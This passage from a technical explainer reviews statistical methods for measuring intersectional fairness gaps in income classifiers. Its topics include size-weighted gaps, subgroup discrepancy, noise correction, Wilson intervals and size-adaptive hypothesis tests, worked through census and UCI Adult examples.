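which gets smaller as the group gets smaller. In model A, the rate for the 15 Native American women has a 95% margin of error of about 25 points, but after weighting the margin is only 0.05 points. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with a large enough sample, the weighted gaps are close to their population values for all groups at once. This holds even for an infinite collection of groups, provided the rules that define them are simple enough. No such guarantee is possible for unweighted gaps, because some groups may have almost nobody in the sample.

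There is also an ethical argument for weighting groups by size, since a disparity in a large group affects more people. Compared with model A, model B misses 200 more White women, 18 more Black men and 9 more Black women. It identifies 3 more Native American women and 80 more White men. The maximum gap shrinks by 9 points because of the 3 Native American women, while the size-weighted gap grows. Comparing the models by the size-weighted gap seems more reasonable here.

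Weighting gaps by group size means that small groups hardly count. Foulds and colleagues give the example of a model that selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, the size-weighted gap is 17.5 points. It falls to 6.3 points for a minority of 10% and to 0.7 points for a minority of 1%, although the selection rates stay the same. Differential fairness gives an ε of 2.08 in all three cases. In UCI Adult, Foulds and colleagues found that a group's weighted gap tended to increase with its size, so a small minority would rarely determine the final figure.

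Himmelreich and colleagues base two objections on this. The first is that the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others, particularly when the small groups include historically disadvantaged ones. Under size weighting, a group one-tenth the size of another can have a disparity ten times as large and still pass. The smallest groups have no protection at all, because two rates can differ by at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, any group with less than 1% of the population passes however the model treats it.

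Groups of this size occur in the income data. Němeček and colleagues trained models on California's ACSIncome records with a tolerance of 0.01 for the weighted gap in false positive rates. In the California sample of Pfohl and colleagues, the merged "Other" group made up 0.94% of people. A model could wrongly predict a high income for every low earner in a group that small and still be within the tolerance.

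The second objection is that weighting gaps by group size can discourage researchers from collecting more data on small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues imagine a model that is right for 15% of a small group and 85% of people overall. If the group is 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the researcher collects more records until the group is 20% of the data, the weighted gap becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 (the paper misprints this as .014). A model that passed before would now fail, though its accuracy for the group is the same. The example holds overall accuracy at 85%, but overall accuracy would fall as the group's share grew. Accounting for this lowers the second gap to about 0.11, still some 16 times the first.

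They tested this by training models on datasets that included between 10% and 100% of a small group's records. In UCI Adult and a bank marketing dataset, the weighted gap increased for every small group as its records were added back. In a medical dataset and the Titanic passenger list, the pattern was less regular, but the gap mostly increased too. When they varied the size of the whole dataset instead, the weighted gap stayed level in UCI Adult and tended to fall in the other three. The penalty therefore applies to collecting extra data on one small group, not to collecting more data in general.

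For census data, the lack of protection for small groups is the more serious of the two objections, because it follows from their true size. Survey weights address the other objection. The definition of Kearns and colleagues uses a group's share of the population, which oversampling does not change, so a researcher who calculates the shares with the survey weights can add records for Native Americans without making the model look worse.

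### A minimum standard for every group

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking whether a model performs well enough for every group, instead of whether it performs equally well. The worst group's rate does this in its simplest form, and nobody can improve it by making the model worse for other groups. But a single unlucky group of 15 people can set it. Their version therefore calculates a range for each group,

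r_g ± 1.64 × √(r_g(1 − r_g) / n_g),

where n_g is the number of people used to calculate the rate. The "optimist's" summary is the lowest upper limit of any group, and the "pessimist's" summary is the lowest lower limit. The optimist presumes that the model meets a standard until the data show otherwise, and the pessimist presumes the opposite. They use accuracy as their example, but the formula works for true positive rates too:

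| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist's summary | 58.7%, set by Black women | 55.7%, set by Black women |
| Pessimist's summary | 19.3%, set by Native American women | 39.3%, set by Native American women |

The optimist prefers model A and the pessimist prefers model B. The data include only 15 Native American women, so their rate in model A could plausibly be anywhere from very low to fairly high. The group doesn't affect the optimist's summary because its rate could be fairly high, but the possibility of a very low rate determines the pessimist's.

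Both summaries depend on the number of people in a group, not on the group's share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's version could discourage data collection, because more records might expose a problem. In their experiments on 18 datasets, both summaries tended to rise with more data. But they scored the models partly on training records, so this is weak evidence of what would happen with new people.

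The pessimist's summary seems the better choice when a wrong decision would do serious harm. For the smallest census groups, it will usually be so low that it mainly shows that more data is needed.

### Maximum subgroup discrepancy

In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) compare each group's share of two sets of people, such as those a model selects and those it doesn't. The maximum subgroup discrepancy is the largest difference between the two shares for any group, including both broad groups, such as women, and intersectional ones.

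The same calculation can be applied to high earners alone. In model A, White men are 60.6% of the high earners the model identifies and 43.0% of those it misses. This difference of 17.6 points is the largest for any group. White men also have the largest difference in model B, at 27.9 points, and in model C, at 11.3 points.

This is the same order as for the size-weighted gap. A group's share of the identified high earners is w_g r_g / r, and its share of the missed ones is w_g(1 − r_g) / (1 − r). Subtracting the second from the first gives

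w_g(r_g − r) / (r(1 − r)).

The numerator is the size-weighted gap, apart from the sign, and the denominator is the same for every group. Němeček and colleagues proved the equivalent result for selection rates in 2026. For a given model, the two measures always give the same worst group. But they can rank the fairness of two models differently, because the denominator depends on each model's overall rate.

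The objection about small groups therefore also applies to the newer measure. A group that makes up 1% of both sets can't have a discrepancy above 1 percentage point. Němeček and colleagues accept that neglecting small groups is a shortcoming, but argue that checking all the groups researchers can check is still valuable.

The measure needs relatively little data when there are many attributes, because the required sample grows in proportion to the number of yes-or-no attributes. For several older ways of comparing two distributions, it can grow exponentially. But the proven bound is loose. With ten such attributes, enough for nine race codes and sex, and 80,000 records in the smaller set, the true discrepancy is at most about 5 points above the measured one with 95% confidence. That margin is several times a small race group's entire share of the data.

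The estimates were steadier in practice than the bound suggests. When Němeček and colleagues calculated the measure on census samples of increasing size, from 1,000 records to the full data, the estimates settled quickly. One of the tests compared Californians above and below the $50,000 threshold. The search considered only groups with at least ten records.

When there are many groups, the hard part is finding the one with the largest disparity. Four protected attributes in California's ACSIncome data give 1,229 possible groups, and 12 attributes in the public health insurance task give 56 million. Němeček and colleagues use an optimisation method that can prove it has found the group with the largest disparity without listing every group. In 2026 they compared it with GerryFair, search software based on the work of Kearns and colleagues. When both searched the same broad class of groups,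 the optimisation method consistently found larger disparities, so GerryFair may pass a model whose disparity exceeds the tolerance. The open-source toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) calculates the maximum subgroup discrepancy and can also test a single chosen group against a tolerance.

A different criticism covers most of these measures, old and new. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, argue that intersectional discrimination in the legal sense is more than the sum of separate disadvantages. For race and sex, they measure the extra part as

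P(White men) − P(White women) − P(Black men) + P(Black women),

where each P is the group's probability of a favourable outcome. Using true positive rates, model A gives 80 − 68 − 66 + 54 = 0. Black women are 26 points behind White men, but a 12-point gap by sex and a 14-point gap by race account for all of it.

Kanubala and Valera generated artificial loan decisions with different kinds of bias and applied four measures, including versions of differential fairness and the size-weighted gap. The measures responded more strongly when the disadvantages of race and sex added up than when only the combination mattered. This is a good reason not to present a large maximum gap as proof of a specifically intersectional effect. The gap still matters, because a Black woman whom the model misses is harmed just as much when the disadvantages are additive.

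### The order of the groups

A model can have a small gap and still put the same group last every time. Wang and colleagues tested this on Black women, Black men, White women and White men in the 2018 California ACSIncome data. They trained an ordinary neural network and five fairness methods five times each, and ranked the groups by true positive rate from 1 (highest) to 4 (lowest). Their true positive rates are again average probabilities.

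| Method | Maximum gap | Average rank of the group with the lowest base rate | Average rank of the group with the highest base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 13.9 points | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Reweighting the training records | 2.8 points | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Training with adjusted error costs | 3.0 points | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Penalty based on differential fairness | 4.7 points | 3.6 | 1.0 |
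| Random mixture of several models | 18.2 points | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Method of Kearns and colleagues | 6.7 points | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Reweighting reduced the maximum gap from 13.9 to 2.8 points, but with this and every other method, the group with the lowest base rate still ranked, on average, below the group with the highest. Wang and colleagues consider this important because small disadvantages can accumulate. If every lender's model puts the same group slightly behind, its members can't escape the disadvantage by applying elsewhere.

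The evidence is clearest for the last three methods, where the group with the highest base rate came first in every run. It is weaker for reweighting, because a random order would give each group an average rank of 2.5, and an average of 3.0 over five runs could easily arise by chance.

For larger numbers of groups, Wang and colleagues measure how closely the order of the true positive rates follows the order of the base rates. They use Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank correlation. Take every pair of groups and count the pairs that are in the same order on both lists (C) and those in opposite orders (D). For n groups without ties,

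τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no overall relationship between them.

Suppose the base rates are 50% for White men, 35% for Black men, 25% for White women and 20% for Black women, and model A's true positive rates, in the same order, are 80%, 66%, 68% and 54%. Five of the six pairs of groups rank the same way on both measures and one, Black men and White women, is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the true positive rates were 70.3%, 70.1%, 70.2% and 70.0%, τ would still be 0.67, although the maximum gap would fall from 26 points to 0.3. The gap can also be large when τ is zero, as with true positive rates of 80%, 40%, 50% and 60%, where it is 40 points.

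The best method can therefore depend on which measure is used. Moving all the rates closer together without changing their order reduces the maximum gap but leaves τ unchanged. A method can also improve τ by changing the order, without much effect on the gap, if one group's rate remains far below the others. In an ACSIncome experiment with many more than four groups, the method of Kearns and colleagues had the smallest maximum gap, while reweighting had the lowest rank correlation. Five of the six methods, counting the ordinary network, still had a statistically significant correlation between base rates and true positive rates.

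Reweighting had the smallest maximum gap in the four-group experiment, so the best method changed with the groups even though the summary measure was the same.

When groups have few people, random error in their rates can change their order. This tends to push the rank correlation τ towards zero, making the model look less tied to existing inequalities than it is. The same error tends to inflate the maximum gap, so a low τ alongside a large maximum gap may mean only that many of the groups are too small to rank reliably.

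Wang and colleagues recommend reporting results for every group before anyone uses a model, and reserving summaries for the many comparisons made during development. Race and sex give at most 18 rows, which fit in one table. If a summary appears without that table, readers need at least the names of the groups that determine it and the number of high earners in each. "A maximum gap of 40 points, between 4,000 White men and 15 Native American women" is much harder to misread than "a maximum gap of 40 points".

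## Correcting for the error that small groups add to a reported gap

A model can treat every group equally and still show a gap in the test data. Each group's measured rate is its true rate (the rate among everyone the sample represents) plus an error that depends on who happened to be sampled. These errors differ between groups, and a summary such as the maximum gap includes those differences in the measured disparity.

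### The standard error of a group's rate

The standard error is the typical size of this sampling error. For a group with a true rate p, measured on n people, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

Having four times as many people halves it. For a selection rate, n is everyone in the group, but for a true positive rate it is only the group's high earners. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, write the squared standard error in terms of headcount:

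TPR × (1 − TPR) / (headcount × base rate).

A low base rate therefore raises the standard error. In Hsu and colleagues' data, the merged Native American and Pacific Islander group had little more than half the base rate of the other groups. With the same headcount and true positive rate as another group, its standard error would be about a third larger.

Singh and colleagues also trained boosted trees on ACS income records. They found a demographic parity gap of 9 points and an equal opportunity gap of 11 points, with true positive rates of 79% for White people and 68% for Black people. To have an 80% chance of detecting these gaps, a researcher would need 855 records for demographic parity and 1,379 for equal opportunity, assuming roughly equal numbers from each group. Black people made up only 7% of the data, and at that share the same formula gives more than 3,000 records for the demographic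 parity gap.

Defining groups by more attributes quickly makes them small. One test case in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) divides 4,522 training records from UCI Adult into 228 groups, which average about 20 people and 5 high earners each. If the true rate is 60%, an estimate from 5 high earners has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

### Gaps between groups that are truly equal

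Suppose a model's true positive rate is 60% for every group, and the test data contain 100 high earners from each. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. With groups of this size, the measured rates are well approximated by independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The gap expected from chance alone, between the highest and lowest measured rates, is then the standard error times a factor that depends only on the number of groups.

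| Groups | Expected gap, in standard errors | Expected gap with 100 high earners per group | Expected gap with 1,800 high earners split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 5.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 6 | 2.53 | 12.4 points | 7.2 points |
| 18 | 3.64 | 17.8 points | 17.8 points |

The groups do not really differ in any of these cases. With 100 high earners per group, the gap grows as the number of groups rises because more draws give more extreme values. The last column is closer to what happens when researchers cross race with sex, which divides the same people into smaller groups. Each group's standard error then grows too, and the expected gap rises almost tenfold. These gaps are averages, and among 18 equal groups of 100, the gap would exceed 24 points about one time in twenty.

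Real groups differ in size, which increases the gap that chance produces. In the earlier six-group example, Model A has 7,140 high earners, 40 of them Native American. If all six groups had a true rate of 74%, chance would produce a gap of about 15 points, by the same approximation, which is rougher here. With six equal groups and the same total, the gap would be about 3 points.

A single fixed tolerance works badly when group sizes differ. With a limit of 10 percentage points, 18 groups of 100 people with no true differences between them would almost always fail, while a real gap of 8 points between two groups of several thousand would usually pass. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that standard metrics often flag intersectional groups for what is essentially noise, and that rigid thresholds miss significant disparities in larger groups.

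### Which summaries are too large, and why

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising many groups:

- the maximum gap
- the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest
- the largest distance from the average group
- the average distance from the average group
- the variance across groups
- the generalized entropy index, an inequality measure that some fairness software uses

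All six are biased upwards in the statistical sense, meaning that their average over many samples is higher than the true value.

If two groups have the same true rate, chance is as likely to put the first group 5 points ahead as 5 points behind, so the errors cancel on average. But a summary that ignores the sign shows a 5-point gap in both cases. Lum and colleagues prove the bias for the two distance measures with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least the absolute value of the average. The same inequality applies to the maximum gap, because the highest measured rate is, on average, at least as high as the highest true rate, and the lowest is at least as low as the lowest true rate.

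For the variance, they derive the exact size of the bias. With K groups, where σₖ is the standard error of group k's rate,

expected observed variance = true variance + (σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / K.

Lum and colleagues tested all six summaries by simulation. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, spaced the groups' true rates evenly from a lower limit up to 90%, and drew 1,000 samples for each setting. Every summary overestimated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. They point out that this steady growth depends on the even split. A few groups of very uneven size can produce a larger bias than many equal groups, and the race groups in the census data are very uneven in size.

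### The corrected variance

Since the bias of the variance has a known formula, a researcher can estimate it and subtract it:

corrected variance = observed variance − (σ̂₁² + … + σ̂_K²) / K,

where σ̂ₖ² is the estimated squared standard error, usually the measured rate times one minus the rate, divided by n. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of separate studies have long used it. It also works with other estimates of the standard error, so someone using survey weights can substitute the variance from the replicate weights.

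In the example with true rates of 60%, each squared standard error is 24 (in squared percentage points). The observed variance averages 24 whether there are 2, 6 or 18 groups of 100, and the correction reduces it to about zero. The variance doesn't grow with the number of groups because it averages over all of them, while the maximum gap depends only on the highest and lowest rates. Taking the square root converts the variance back to percentage points.

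By chance, the observed variance is sometimes smaller than the amount subtracted, which gives a negative result. Lum and colleagues follow the usual practice of reporting zero in that case, because a true variance can't be negative. This brings back a little upward bias. If the groups are truly equal, the negative and positive results would average out to zero, and replacing the negative ones with zeros raises that average. Researchers who average results over several samples should therefore keep the negative values until they have taken the average.

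The estimated standard errors are unreliable in tiny groups. If a model identifies all three of a group's high earners, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the rate were certain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes how this estimate shrinks toward zero as a small group's rate approaches 0% or 100%. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the estimate right on average, but it is undefined for a group of one. Lum and colleagues report that many combinations of race and ten-year age band in UCI Adult contain a single person.

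### Uncertainty intervals

The corrected variance is still an estimate from one sample, so it needs an interval around it. The bootstrap is a common way to calculate one. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from each group's records, with replacement, recalculates the corrected variance, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Lum and colleagues found that this fails even with the corrected variance, because resampling adds a second layer of error. The original rates already differ from the true ones, and the resampled rates differ again from the original ones. The squared error is therefore nearly twice as large as the single correction assumes. For each resampled rate Y*, they subtract

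2Y*(1 − Y*) / n − Y*(1 − Y*) / n²

in place of Y*(1 − Y*) / n. They call this the double-corrected estimator.

Each test simulation had 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups either all had 50 people or ranged from 10 to 90, and their true rates were either all 80% or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulations in which a 95% interval contained the true variance.

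| Groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were equal, the ordinary interval never contained the true value. A researcher who followed the standard advice to report an interval could still confidently announce a disparity that doesn't exist. The double-corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time or more. The simulation was a fairly easy test of the method, since even its smallest group had 10 people, more than some intersectional groups in a small state.

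### What the correction changes on UCI Adult

Lum and colleagues then trained boosted trees on 70% of UCI Adult and tested them on the remaining 30%, where they predicted income correctly for 87.3% of people. They calculated the variance of selection rates, false positive rates and true positive rates across 5 race groups, 8 age groups and the 40 combinations of race and age.

The correction made the largest difference for true positive rates. The uncorrected intervals for race and for age excluded zero, which would normally count as strong evidence of a disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included it.

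The group sizes help explain this. White people were 86% of the test set, and American Indians and Eskimos (the dataset's label) were 0.9%, or about 130 people. In the version of UCI Adult that Hsu and colleagues used, the smallest race group had a base rate of 14%. At that rate, 130 people would include about 18 high earners, so a true positive rate of 60% would have a standard error of nearly 12 percentage points.

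A model can treat race groups unequally even when the interval includes zero. The variance gives a group of 130 people the same weight as one of 12,000, so noise in the small groups can hide a clear difference between large ones. The corrected variance therefore doesn't refute the 11.5-point equal opportunity gap between White and Black people that Ding and colleagues found in the 1994 data. A researcher interested in one pair of groups should compare that pair directly.

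### Comparing different groupings

Uncorrected disparities from different groupings are not comparable, even for the same model and test data. Lum and colleagues give the example of a researcher who checks a model by age, with 15 groups, and by language, with 40. If the true variation between groups is identical and people are spread evenly across them, every disparity measure they studied will tend to be larger for language. The researcher might then work on the wrong attribute and reduce the model's accuracy in the process.

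Lum made the same point at a 2022 workshop. The slides, reprinted in the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), warn that biased summaries "cannot be compared fairly across different grouping methods". They list a correction for the maximum gap as future work.

Subtracting the gap that chance would produce among equal groups doesn't properly correct the maximum gap, because the bias depends on the true differences between groups. With two groups of 100 high earners and a true rate of 60% for both, chance adds 5.5 points on average. If the true rates are 20 points apart, with similar standard errors, chance adds almost nothing on average, because sampling error rarely reverses the order of the groups. Subtracting 5.5 points would then understate the real gap.

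Splitting the test data avoids this problem. The researcher finds the highest and lowest groups in one half and measures the difference between those two groups in the other half. With 18 groups of 100 records and no real differences between them, the gap would average about 25 points in the first half and zero in the second. When real differences exist, the second-half estimate tends to be too low, because the groups chosen from the first half may not be the true highest and lowest. It is also noisy, since it uses only half the records.

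### Separating real differences from noise

In the six-group example, splitting the three races by sex raised model A's maximum gap from 22.9 to 40 points. A researcher can check how much of this 17-point increase could be due to chance by shuffling the sex labels among the high earners of each race and recalculating the gap. The shuffled groups have the same sizes as the real ones but no systematic difference by sex.

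Averaged over all possible shuffles, the gap is about 30 points. Chance alone therefore accounts for about 7 of the 17 points, which leaves about 10 for real differences by sex. The two ends of the gap look very different:

| | Three races | Race and sex | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate | 75.4% | 80% | 75.9% |
| Lowest rate | 52.5% | 40% | 46.0% |
| Maximum gap | 22.9 points | 40 points | 29.9 points |

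Splitting by sex raises the highest rate by 4.6 points, while shuffling raises it by only half a point. This part of the increase in the gap is almost certainly real, because it comes from thousands of White men and women. The lowest rate falls by 12.5 points, but shuffling alone lowers it by 6.5 points. The remaining 6 points could also be due to chance, since about 7% of shuffles produce a gap of at least 40 points.

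The corrected variance gives a similar answer. In squared points:

| | Three races | Race and sex | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed variance | 136.1 | 185.1 | 49.0 |
| Average squared standard error | 22.2 | 45.5 | 23.3 |
| Corrected variance | 113.9 | 139.6 | 25.7 |

Nearly half of the increase is noise. The correction also removes noise that was already in the comparison of races, which shuffling by sex does not remove. The Native American rate of 52.5% comes from 40 people and has a standard error of about 8 points. Unlike the maximum gap, the variance can fall when groups are split, because every group counts equally. Two groups with rates of 80% and 40% have a variance of 800, but splitting the second group into two that each have a rate of 40% lowers the variance to 533.

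### Estimating small groups by pooling

The methods so far correct the summary without changing each group's estimated rate. Another approach is to improve those estimates first. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need with 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race or ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

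Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression that predicts each group's rate from its attributes and their combinations, instead of dropping or merging small groups. An estimate for Native American women would then draw on data from Native American men and from women of other races. A penalty limits how closely the regression follows each small group's measured rate. On two real datasets and several partly artificial ones, the estimates were considerably more accurate than rates measured separately for each group, especially for small groups.

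A simpler relative of this method, which they use as a comparison, moves each rate towards the average of all groups:

new rate = average + B × (measured rate − average), where B = true variance / (true variance + squared standard error).

For model A, the average of the six rates is 61.3% and the corrected variance is 139.6. The rate for Native American women has a squared standard error of 160, so B is 0.47 and the rate moves from 40% to 51.4%. The rate for white men has a squared standard error of only 0.4, so it stays at 79.9%. The maximum gap shrinks from 40 to about 29 points.

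Pooling gives more accurate rates on average, but it assumes that the small groups resemble the others. If the model really identifies only 40% of high-earning Native American women, pooling hides 11 points of the disparity. Pooled rates also tend to vary less than the true rates, so a gap calculated from them can be too small. A researcher who reports a pooled rate should also give the raw rate and the number of high earners.

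*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a summary that discounts noise more severely. It calculates a confidence interval for the difference between each group and everyone else, and counts only the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. With a simple 95% interval, Native American women in model A are 34 points below everyone else, but only 9 of those points count. White men are 14 points above everyone else, and 12 count. The score is the average of the counted points over all groups. This method rarely reports noise as a disparity, but it counts a real disparity as zero when there are too few data to confirm it.

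### Signs that a gap is mostly noise

The clearest sign that small groups are adding error to a reported gap is that the worst group changes when the researcher splits the records into training and test sets differently. If 18 groups of equal size have the same true rate, the same group will come last in two independent test sets only about one time in 18. The worst group can also change when the differences are real. If model A's measured rates were exactly right, a group other than Native American women would still come last in nearly one in five new test sets of the same size.

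Agreement between splits is weaker evidence than it seems because all the splits come from one file. If a group has only 30 high earners in the whole file, the same few people will appear in the test set repeatedly. Retraining the model on each split also changes its predictions, so differences between splits reflect both sampling error and changes in the model. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* cites work by Barrainkua and colleagues reporting that fairness conclusions in general can be unstable under resampling.

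Another sign of sampling error is that some of the smallest groups have the highest rates and others the lowest, while the large groups are close together in the middle. Sampling error is a more likely explanation for this pattern than the model doing badly for small groups, though it may well do that too. Rates of exactly 0%, 50% or 100% usually mean that a group has only a few high earners.

More data should also shrink a gap that comes from noise. Using a five-year file instead of a one-year file would reduce the expected gap among the 18 equal groups from 17.8 points to about 8. A real gap would stay roughly the same if the researcher kept the threshold, filters and model fixed.

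## Deciding whether a small group's disparity is real

In the six-group example, model A identified 6 of the 15 high-earning Native American women, a true positive rate of 40%. Its rate was 80% for White men and 54% for Black women. An auditor has to decide whether the model does worse for Native American women in general, or whether these 15 women happened to be hard to classify. The corrected variance doesn't show which is true, because it measures how much the rates differ across all groups, not whether one group's rate is low.

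### A confidence interval for one group

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 95% of samples. The usual method extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, which gives 15% to 65% here. It fails when the measured rate is 0% or 100%, because the estimated standard error is then zero.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every candidate rate p that satisfies

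|measured rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

so the standard error comes from the candidate rate instead of the measured one. Writing m for the measured rate and z for 1.96, the limits are

(m + z²/2n ± z × √(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For a rate of 6 out of 15, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 20% to 64%. For a group with three high earners, all missed by the model, the usual normal-approximation interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 56%. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), an open-source toolbox for checking medical models group by group, uses Wilson intervals for rates of this kind.

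The interval for Native American women excludes the 80% rate for White men but includes the 54% rate for Black women. If the true rate for Native American women were 80%, about one in 1,300 samples of 15 women would have six or fewer correct predictions, compared with about one in five if it were 54%.

Comparing one group's interval with another group's measured rate treats the second rate as exact. This matters little when the second group is 4,000 White men, but more when it is 300 Black women, whose interval is 48% to 60%. An interval for the difference accounts for sampling error in both rates. By Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals, the rate for Native American women is between 16 and 60 points below the rate for White men. It could be anywhere from 35 points below to 11 points above the rate for Black women.

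The auditor can therefore conclude that the model misses high-earning Native American women more often than high-earning White men, though the size of the gap is very uncertain. The evidence does not show whether the model treats Native American women worse than Black women or treats the two groups equally.

These intervals assume independent records. Herlihy and colleagues tested speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that particular combinations of race and sex had an effect beyond race and sex separately. That evidence disappeared, and the intervals became much wider, when they first averaged the recordings for each speaker. The problem should be milder in census data, because few households contribute anything close to 40 records, the average per speaker in that study, but two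 of the 15 women could be sisters living together.

### Size-adaptive testing

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose replacing a fixed tolerance, such as 10 points for every group, with a test that takes account of group size. It starts from the assumption that a group has the same true rate as everyone else and asks whether the data contradict this. For the equal opportunity gap, it works as follows:

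1. Count the high earners the model identifies and the ones it misses, both in the group and among everyone else. This gives four counts.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, use the large-sample test, known as a Wald test. Divide the gap by its standard error, √(r_g(1 − r_g)/n_g + r_rest(1 − r_rest)/n_rest), and report a violation if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.
3. If any count is below 30, use the Bayesian test. Start with a "flat prior", which treats every possible set of rates as equally likely, and update it with the counts. Then draw many random sets of rates from the updated distribution and calculate the gap in each.
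4. Take the middle 95% of those gaps as the interval, and report a violation if it excludes zero.

In the Bayesian step, a single group's rate follows a beta distribution with parameters h + 1 and m + 1, where h is the number of high earners identified and m is the number missed. For Native American women, the parameters are 7 and 10, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 20% to 65%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

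The next table applies the procedure to model A. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the group's true rate equalled everyone else's. For the two Native American groups, the table gives the Bayesian equivalent instead.

| Group | High earners | Gap from everyone else | 95% interval | p-value | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 4,000 | +14 points | 12 to 16 | below 0.001 | Yes |
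| White women | 2,500 | −9 points | −11 to −7 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Black men | 300 | −8 points | −14 to −3 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Black women | 300 | −21 points | −27 to −15 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Native American men | 25 | −14 points | −33 to 3 | 0.10 | No |
| Native American women | 15 | −34 points | −54 to −9 | 0.005 | Yes |

A fixed tolerance of 10 points would have flagged the 14-point gap for Native American men and passed the 8-point gap for Black men. The test flags only the gap for Black men, because 300 people are enough to confirm a gap of that size, while 25 Native American men are too few to confirm even the larger one.

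Results from UCI Adult illustrate why small groups need the Bayesian test. These are intervals for the gap in selection rates:

| Group | People | Large-sample interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" race, under 18, female | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 points | −19.0 to 48.8 points |
| Asian or Pacific Islander, over 65, male | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White, over 65, female | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
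| Black | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The large-sample method gives a falsely precise range of about 1 point for the gap of a group of two people. Bootstrapping has the same problem, because resampling two people with the same prediction always produces that prediction.

The drawback of the flat prior is that it pulls small groups' estimated rates towards 50%. If a group has two people and the model selects neither, the Bayesian estimate of the group's selection rate is 25%, higher than the roughly 20% for everyone else. Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on the training data. These narrowed the intervals for the smallest groups and made almost no difference for groups of several hundred.

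The choice of 30 as the cutoff made little difference. Over 20 random splits of UCI Adult, the procedure reported 1,097 violations with a cutoff of 30, and between 1,096 and 1,098 with every cutoff tested from 10 to 1,000. With a cutoff of 1, which uses the large-sample test almost everywhere, it reported 1,159.

### Limits on detection

Some groups are too small for any pattern of predictions to count as evidence of a disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many negative predictions a group needs before the test reports one:

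| Share of all people with a negative prediction | What the test needs |
|---|---|
| 30% | At least 6 negatives in a group of 10 |
| 40% | At least 8 negatives in a group of 10 |
| 50% | At least 9 negatives in a group of 10 |
| 90% | At least 35 people, all with negative predictions |

If 90% of all people get a negative prediction, a group of 10 would contain about nine negatives on average, so ten out of ten is not surprising. With a flat prior, the upper limit for the selection rate of an all-negative group of n people is 1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1)). This limit drops below 10% only when n reaches 35.

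The limits are different for true positive rates, because model A identifies 74% of high earners and misses 26%. If a group had only two high earners and the model missed both, that would count as a violation. Chance alone would produce this result in 6.8% of groups with two high earners, although the test is supposed to allow only 2.5% in each direction. The Bayesian test therefore doesn't guarantee its nominal error rate for the smallest groups. An advantage is harder to detect than a disadvantage, because a group would need 12 high earners and the model would have to identify all of them.

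A test that can detect a disparity may still be likely to miss it. With 15 high earners, the test reports a disadvantage if the model identifies seven or fewer. If the model's true identification rate for high-earning Native American women were 54%, about 20 points below everyone else's, this would happen in only 38% of samples. A "no violation" result for a group this small is therefore very weak evidence that the model treats the group fairly.

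In very large groups, by contrast, the test flags differences that hardly matter, because it tests whether the gap is exactly zero. With 100,000 high earners in each of two groups and rates near 60%, a gap of half a percentage point would be statistically significant.

Ferrara and colleagues ran their main experiments on UCI Adult and COMPAS, with German credit records and Portuguese student records in an appendix. They did not use Folktables. On UCI Adult, they trained boosted trees on two-thirds of the records and tested every group defined by race, age, sex or a combination of these. They compared the gap in selection rates with a fixed tolerance of 10 points.

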